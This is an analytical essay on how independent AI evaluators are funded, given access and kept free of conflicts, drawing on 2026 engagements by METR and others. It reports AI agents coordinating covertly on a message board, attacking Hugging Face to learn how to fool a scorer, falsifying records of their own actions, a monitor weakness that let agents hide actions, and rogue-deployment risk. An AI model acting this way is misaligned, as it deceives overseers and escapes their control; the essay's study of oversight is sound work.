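A tester's fee and terms can make good work impossible before anyone applies pressure. This finding transfers to AI more easily than the others. Gujarat's auditors could not afford to take all the samples on 24,000 rupees, and SecureBio could not do its planned work on the Astra model in four days. In Gujarat, researchers solved the fee problem by setting a fee that covered a proper audit. A pooled fund could do the same for AI testers' costs, but only the developer can give them more time with an unreleased model, so developers would need a legal duty to provide it.

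Separating testers from developers could also reduce what testers learn. If Bonsall is right, rating agencies gained useful information from their contracts with issuers. AI testers depend even more on what developers choose to share. A law that stops developers from choosing their testers should therefore give the assigned tester a right to the same access a chosen tester would have had.

Random assignment works best when there are many companies and many inspectors. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 27 audit firms shared the treatment plants, so no firm depended much on any one plant. By contrast, six AI company heads signed the September accord, and only a handful of organisations can test for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If three testers were qualified and a fund assigned them at random, each would test a given developer about one time in three. A tester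 would expect to test the same company again soon, and the company could still offer it jobs, computing credits or other contracts. Limits on outside business, like those on accountants after Enron, would therefore matter more in AI than they did in Gujarat.

Other remedies are easier because there are few developers. A government could station two resident inspectors at each of six companies with a staff of twelve. It would have to find people with the right skills, and Davis-Besse suggests that they would need to test things as well as attend meetings. Boeing's experience is a reason for the government to employ the inspectors itself, and the same concern about independence applies to outside evaluators whom AI companies invite to work on their premises.

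Spot checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same pollutants at the same chimney with the same equipment, typically about ten days later, and a large difference was good evidence of carelessness or fraud. With AI models, two honest testers can get different scores because they used different prompts, harnesses or token budgets. Paying testers to agree would be a mistake, because the one who finds a danger the others missed may be the best of them. Such payments would also encourage everyone to run the same standard tests.

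A checker could instead examine how the tester worked, by rerunning part of the test from the tester's logs while the model was still available or by rescoring a sample of the transcripts. Either check would catch invented results and careless scoring, but not whether the tester chose the wrong tasks or gave up too soon.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman that could help with testers who give up too soon. Under the proposal, the inspector's employer secretly changes something the inspector should notice, then checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the organiser could train a model to have a particular dangerous skill or hidden habit and send it to testers. This would give the organiser the reference value that proficiency tests for AI otherwise lack. The model would have to look like an ordinary commission, because testers who recognised it would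 try harder than usual.

The research on drug trials suggests a cheaper measure. If bias enters through the choice of comparison and the decision to publish, checking the quality of a finished report will miss much of it. AI testers could register their plans before they see the model and publish every result, including unremarkable ones. The preregistration that the International Network recommends is an internal record, so it restrains only the testing bodies that choose to follow it. A public register would let outsiders notice when a developer or tester had quietly dropped a test. Testers could leave dangerous details out of the register.

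Better reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them, and did. Doubling inspections while penalties remained unlikely had no clear effect. The fines in Illinois are small and the September accord has none, so an honest and independent tester might report a danger accurately and see the company release the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model is closer to the threat that made Gujarat's dirtiest plants clean up.

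## Reports from evaluators given access inside AI companies

Nobody outside an AI company can examine its unreleased models, its training runs or the systems that monitor its AI agents unless the company gives them access. Several companies gave evaluators access in 2026, mostly METR, and the resulting reports are the best evidence of what closer access reveals. The terms of access differed each time, which affects how much anyone can conclude from the reports.

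### What each kind of access can support

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface. This can be enough to show that the model is dangerous, but it can seldom show that the model is safe. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, accepted that researchers can attack public systems without special permission, but concluded that full assurance will often require the developer's cooperation.

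A developer can cooperate by giving evaluators versions of a model that the public never sees. In June, METR (2026) tested both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Testing these versions helps evaluators support claims about what a model can do, and reading the reasoning helps them notice cheating. Neither shows them how the company uses the model or whether the company's monitors would catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, as they had for its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

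Evaluators with access to company documents and data can check a company's argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about AI speeding up AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's finding did not establish that the risk was high. Reviewers who work from documents also depend on the company to hand over the ones that matter.

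The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need to explain why a model misbehaved. Complete transcripts can establish what happened, and running the same models in similar situations can establish whether they would do it again. Investigators can search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training, and removing parts of that data and retraining could help to show what caused the behaviour. They might also study the model's internal computations for signs that it had recognised a test without mentioning it.

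Evaluators need access to a company's code, records and staff to check claims about the company itself, such as that it monitors its agents or followed its own release policy. An evaluator can have some kinds of access but not others. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach received about 1,300 transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model involved.

### Four engagements in 2026

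| | Frontier Risk Report | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Hugging Face review | Study of Anthropic's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | 21 July to 11 August | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| People | METR staff | One METR and one Redwood researcher | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher | METR staff |
| Access | Best internal models at four companies, raw reasoning, non-public information | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, nine researchers | Training and computing data, scores of unreleased models, interviews |
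| Payment to METR | None | None | None, but about $400,000 in free credits | None |
| Company's power over the public text | Could redact its non-public information | Could redact a short summary | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
| METR could disclose redactions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR checked fixes | Not part of the exercise | No | Out of scope | Not part of the study |

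METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. These terms were better than those of the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement several months later, in June, which suggests that better terms in one engagement do not automatically carry over to the next.

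METR also disclosed the exercise's weaknesses. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It did all this partly to protect its working relationships with them. Leaving out indefensible claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons kept readers from learning which company had the weaker safeguards, which they might well have wanted to know.

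In the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its internal agents. According to Reuters, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

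OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had been expanding the monitoring system while the researchers tested it. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, citing CNBC, reports their explanation that the pilot was never intended to give full public transparency. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the remaining weaknesses are trivial or serious, although it makes sense to withhold the details of a working attack.

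### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board. Some 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

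OpenAI agreed to seven questions and set the period the investigators would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and its planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the full sequence of events appeared only in OpenAI's report, published the same day. METR had not seen that report and could not confirm its claims.

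The visit was planned for two days but became three visits. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They then revised the report substantially. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on the last visit that it referred to an agent. This is some of the clearest evidence available that access changes findings, because the same people investigated the same incident with less data and then with more.

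The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 leaves some doubt, since even if only two messages were untraceable, the true gap could be more than 5 per cent. Still, the check did not depend on OpenAI's assurance, and other evaluators could copy it.

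Nobody could have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, and even if they averaged only one million, the whole set would hold about a billion words, or more than 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that the humans missed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

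The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. OpenAI supplied the model and the credits and set the rate limits, which it raised tenfold at the investigators' request. Checking a sample of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this dependence on OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

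The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, though well-hidden falsifications would be harder to find. Evaluators who rely on logs will increasingly have to check whether the model being investigated could have altered them.

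OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether the redactions had removed anything important. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that its judgement calls had been affected by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but it stood by its conclusions. Few testers disclose this kind of pressure, though readers still cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

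### Eleven weeks on Anthropic's research speed

METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before safety measures can adapt. Anthropic gave METR training data, computing figures, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty.

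Closer access helped METR in two ways. First, METR could include unreleased models when it estimated the speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index. This raised its estimate to 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic published in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, though the difference is small beside the margin of error, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Second, METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, which let it conclude that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

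The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Access also let METR discount these polls as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally.

Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. According to its statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that the public had to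 rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, especially as researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Outside experts might have helped, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

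Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would worsen the risks that worried METR by giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

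The argument about the roadmap is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to go without a second opinion. Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a government institute or another evaluator bound to secrecy, as the FRONTIER Act would require for audit reports sent to officials. The argument also applies most strongly to the most alarming evidence, because competitors would most like to know what speeds up research fastest. If companies redact on that basis alone, the public will see the least evidence where the risk is greatest.

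An earlier case suggests how an outsider could check redactions. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the company's redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR wrote the 2026 study itself, so nobody independent of both sides judged the redactions. Even when METR reviews Anthropic's work, it does not always judge what the company leaves out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the February report.

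### Protecting the company's secrets and the evaluator's notes

AI companies fear that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described two precautions under discussion in October. Company staff could watch evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. In the July pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

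Some of these precautions are necessary, since evaluators may see how a company trains its models. But the ban on working at two companies at once would have serious drawbacks. There are few qualified evaluators, and one who has seen two companies' safeguards can tell if one of them is unusually weak. A waiting period between companies, combined with a strict duty of secrecy, would protect most of the same information and make more use of evaluators' experience.

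Evaluators also need to protect their private test questions, their draft findings and the names of staff who have spoken to them. Keeping this information on the company's devices, or sending it through the company's model, could expose it to the people being assessed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI read the researchers' notes. But a company that learned which weakness the evaluators were looking for could fix only that weakness, and its employees might not speak frankly if they thought their employer could read the notes. A locked facility run by a third party could reduce both risks if the company could inspect what left the facility but not what evaluators wrote inside it.

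Two people familiar with negotiations over publication terms told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

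Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators serves the public poorly. A new evaluator, with no reputation or established relationship, is the easiest to pressure and so most needs the right to publish. Anthropic could correct a newcomer's factual mistakes by commenting on the draft, without having the power to block publication.

### From "employee-like" access to the November agreements

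The promises of closer access began with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 September. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reported that he proposed developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that companies kept to their safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behaved as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised similar access, and the White House accord later that month included a more general pledge to work with outside evaluators.

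Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company's first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test models and safeguards, follow decisions about training and release, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture both expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

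The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter the same day. Besides the limits on ownership, business ties and payment, it called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October. The letter rules out payment by the company only if it depends on the findings, so the Accenture agreement does not breach it on that ground. Accenture could find it harder to meet the ban on other significant business with the company, because it makes money helping organisations to use AI.

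On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

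Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, along with their limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over which testimony readers see.

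Critics thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones pointed out that Apollo and Transluce can deal only with staff OpenAI has approved, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scope of each assessment and the lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio).

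The approved list probably matters more than the missing messages. Employees' messages would contain a lot of irrelevant and private material, and a team of six would need AI agents to search them, with the problems that METR had on the Hugging Face review. An employee who thinks a safeguard is failing can quickly tell an evaluator where to look. But under Apollo's terms, that employee would have to accept that OpenAI might learn of the conversation before it properly began.

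OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than outside testers usually get.

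The four assessments of OpenAI examine models, tests and training. As Mowshowitz observed, none of them sets out to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei's proposal raised that question, and it is the one for which employee-like access matters most. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) was similarly limited, describing outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. It is unclear whether Anthropic will do better, because in September it still had to settle many of the details with Accenture.

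### Three dismissals

In October, while negotiating these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

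Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator too much. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing rules on what staff may share and having an independent person decide doubtful cases before anyone is fired. The Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation, which would be of limited use if it covered evaluators but not the employees who speak to them.

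### What invited evaluators can establish

The companies chose to take part in all these engagements, and usually had a say in the subject, the dates and what the evaluators could see. The engagements therefore cannot show how often AI companies have weak monitoring or misleading risk reports. The companies that refuse may be worse, or may only be more secretive. Companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without this being disclosed, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company did.

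This problem affects unfavourable findings much less. OpenAI had little reason to want outsiders to find gaps in its monitoring, and Anthropic had little reason to want METR to conclude that its public risk report understated the speed-up. Readers can give such findings considerable weight because evaluators reported them despite depending on the company for future access. Reassuring findings, such as METR's statement that nothing important was missing from a report, deserve less weight because the same dependence could make an evaluator slightly too ready to accept them.

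A company might also welcome some bad news. When METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic was calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and evidence that its models were very capable would be unlikely to put off investors before its stock market debut. The finding is therefore a less convincing example of an evaluator resisting a company's interests than METR's criticism of the February risk report, though it may still be correct.

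The engagements also provide little evidence on whether outside access makes companies safer. OpenAI reported that it had repaired the weaknesses found in the July pilot, but no one outside the company has reported checking the repairs. Companies could agree in advance to have the same evaluators return after a set period to test them. That would take a few days and need not reveal more secrets than the first visit did.

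Evaluators could deal with companies withdrawing silently by announcing each engagement when it begins, with its scope, its publication terms and a date for the report. METR allowed companies to leave quietly because it wanted them to take part in an untested process, and some might have refused otherwise. That concession is harder to justify now that the largest developers have publicly promised to admit outsiders.

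## Who funds AI testers and how they are tied to developers

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it access to internal data in August. METR risked less by speaking out than many testers would, because donors pay for most of its work. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk that people will lose control of AI. METR has accepted free access and tokens from AI companies, but no money.

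METR has more money than it used to. Its *Progress Report* (2025) called for about $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026. By 14 August 2026, donors had committed about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. The money may take years to arrive, but a tester with that much pledged can comfortably refuse company fees.

Developers can also influence testers without paying them, for instance through model access, shares, job offers or ownership of the test. A rule that removes one of these ties usually leaves the others in place.

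### Fees, free credits and the next invitation

Anthropic will pay its embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly for now. Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so it doesn't depend on the fee, but it has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. A harsh report on Anthropic's models could make services built on them harder for Accenture to sell.

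Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as part of a field that models itself on larger and older industries. Apollo has a point, because if nobody charged for testing, only organisations with generous donors could do it. But pollution auditors and bond raters became more lenient when the companies they assessed paid them, and AI testers have no obvious protection against the same pressure.

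OpenAI gave METR free credits worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face review, less than 1 per cent of what donors promised METR in those six months. METR could have bought the credits, but it would still have depended on OpenAI for access.

Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argues that people who rely on the industry's computers and models feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access, even when nobody censors them. A company that can cancel a tester's credits can therefore put pressure on the tester during a dispute over a draft without mentioning the credits.

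The hope of another invitation has a similar effect. Between March and November 2026 METR published at least six pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring. If METR lost access to Anthropic, it would lose much of its evidence but none of its income. After the criticism in May, Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release and review two sections of its next risk report. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said METR's staff had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" about its research speed. So criticism does not automatically end a relationship, but this evidence comes from one company, and outsiders never hear about invitations a company decides not to send.

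A company can also exclude a particular critic while still working with the critic's employer. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the teams assessing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict access when evaluators find something worrying. Such an agreement would not stop the developer from declining to invite the same evaluators again.

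### Shares held by rivals and donors

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is an investor in Goodfire, one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led. A rival's stake could give a tester a reason to be harsh on OpenAI or to let useful information reach Anthropic.

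Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is small, which makes this less alarming. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* put Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round, so it bought an even smaller share of the company. By February 2026 investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Menlo Ventures is probably the stronger link, since it is also a large investor in Anthropic and runs a $100 million start-up fund with it.

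Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI deserves more attention than either investor. Goodfire sells tools for understanding and controlling models, so AI developers are natural customers. Its work at OpenAI mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is more like a supplier than an inspector. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not rely on it as an outside check.

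Donors can also own AI shares. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by Eric Schmidt, who made his fortune from Google shares. METR assessed Google in its Frontier Risk Report. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants and whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, helped build Skype and led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. METR's donor list gives no amounts, but it is long and varied, so METR could probably survive losing any one donor.

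METR has become stricter about donations from AI companies' employees. In an earlier post, its founder, Beth Barnes, listed such donations among METR's "conflicting incentives". At that time METR was willing to accept them if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule still allows donations from outside investors in those companies, even investors with much larger stakes than most employees hold.

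Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that ties like these form a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move among all three. His examples include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement among oil companies, tobacco firms or drug makers.

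The charity Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety work, acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff are active in organisations that benefit from its grants or have close personal ties to them.

Bak-Coleman's links show that donors and companies could influence testers, but not that anyone has changed a finding. He made his chart of the links with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes, so each link is worth checking before repeating it. His argument also leaves the direction of any bias unclear. A donor with AI shares might want a reassuring report, but much of this money comes from people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and they might prefer an alarming one. A tester could also have both biases, exaggerating distant dangers while going easy on a company's present failings.

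### AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest

Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, and METR's staff helped to draft it. Its two main rules on conflicts of interest are that the company under assessment must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose any shares that a competitor holds in their organisation.

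Bak-Coleman objects that the question about jobs covers only the present. People can truthfully answer no if they left the company last month, have just finished a consulting contract there or are waiting for an offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the 48 months before they submitted their paper.

Bak-Coleman's most serious example concerns METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR's "no" on the checklist was accurate. But disclosure was a weak response. Anthropic planned to list its shares on the stock market that same month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, and AI companies often pay new staff partly in shares. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether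 a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many would, unless the evaluator had done very little of the work.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's old job. METR did disclose it in its 2025 progress report, which announced his hiring and described him as most recently a data scientist at OpenAI, but few people who read the checklist would think to look there.

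Bak-Coleman's case against Transluce is weaker. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that its GPT-4o model could manipulate people's opinions, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that assessed how the same model handled mental health, a different subject. Hewitt's website mentions the consulting, and OpenAI credits him in its technical document on GPT-4o.

AEF-1's general rule covers every relevant conflict, even those the checklist doesn't ask about, so Bak-Coleman goes too far when he suggests that AEF-1 would treat all these people as independent. But evaluators decide for themselves which conflicts are relevant, and people tend to judge their own conflicts leniently. Adding two questions to the checklist, one about the past four years and one about pending job offers, would leave less to their judgement.

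Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under assessment but not by its competitors. A rival of OpenAI could in principle own a tester that assesses OpenAI, as long as the tester disclosed the shares. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He compares AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which treat a tie to a competing drug or device as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

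The checklist also has no specific question about shares held by a sibling or by the evaluator's donors. Under its confidentiality rules, METR sorts sensitive information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels, from public to closed off even within METR (METR, 2026). This is reasonable when a company does not want its rivals to know it has invited testers in, but it means readers cannot assume that METR has published every tie.

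### A test that the developer owns

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and could see the questions and answers to all but 50, which Epoch held back. The public learned of OpenAI's funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work.

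Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and admitted that it should have insisted on telling contributors about OpenAI's involvement sooner. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But without a written promise or an independent custodian for the problems, other developers had only the two organisations' word that OpenAI was not training on them.

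Epoch later showed that it was willing to publish a result its client, OpenAI, would not have liked. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10 per cent, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because the company may have tested a stronger version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems.

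A developer can still own a tester's questions after it stops paying the tester. If Epoch finished its contract and never took money from OpenAI again, OpenAI would still own the test problems. Paying the tester from a neutral fund would not change this. A tester can avoid this by keeping ownership of its questions.

### Testers inside a national AI programme

The government department that funds AI testing sometimes also promotes AI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds AISI, which tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 the department signed partnership agreements with both companies to bring AI into public services, and it hoped they would invest in Britain. AISI has nevertheless published embarrassing findings about their models, including its account of Claude Mythos 5 attacking a real software project. AISI had also made mistakes in that test, so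 it had reasons of its own to publish the details.

In the United States, NIST, which houses the federal testing centre, renamed and expanded its AI consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with it. The consortium's aims now include building a system for AI evaluation and promoting the use of US-developed AI. ANSI (2026) says members sign research agreements with NIST. NIST now has to promote American AI while measuring it, although the consortium is not a testing body.

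A government can also favour its own industry by judging foreign models harshly. In September 2025 the federal testing centre published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may have been sound, but a reader in a third country would have good reason to want measurements from another tester too.

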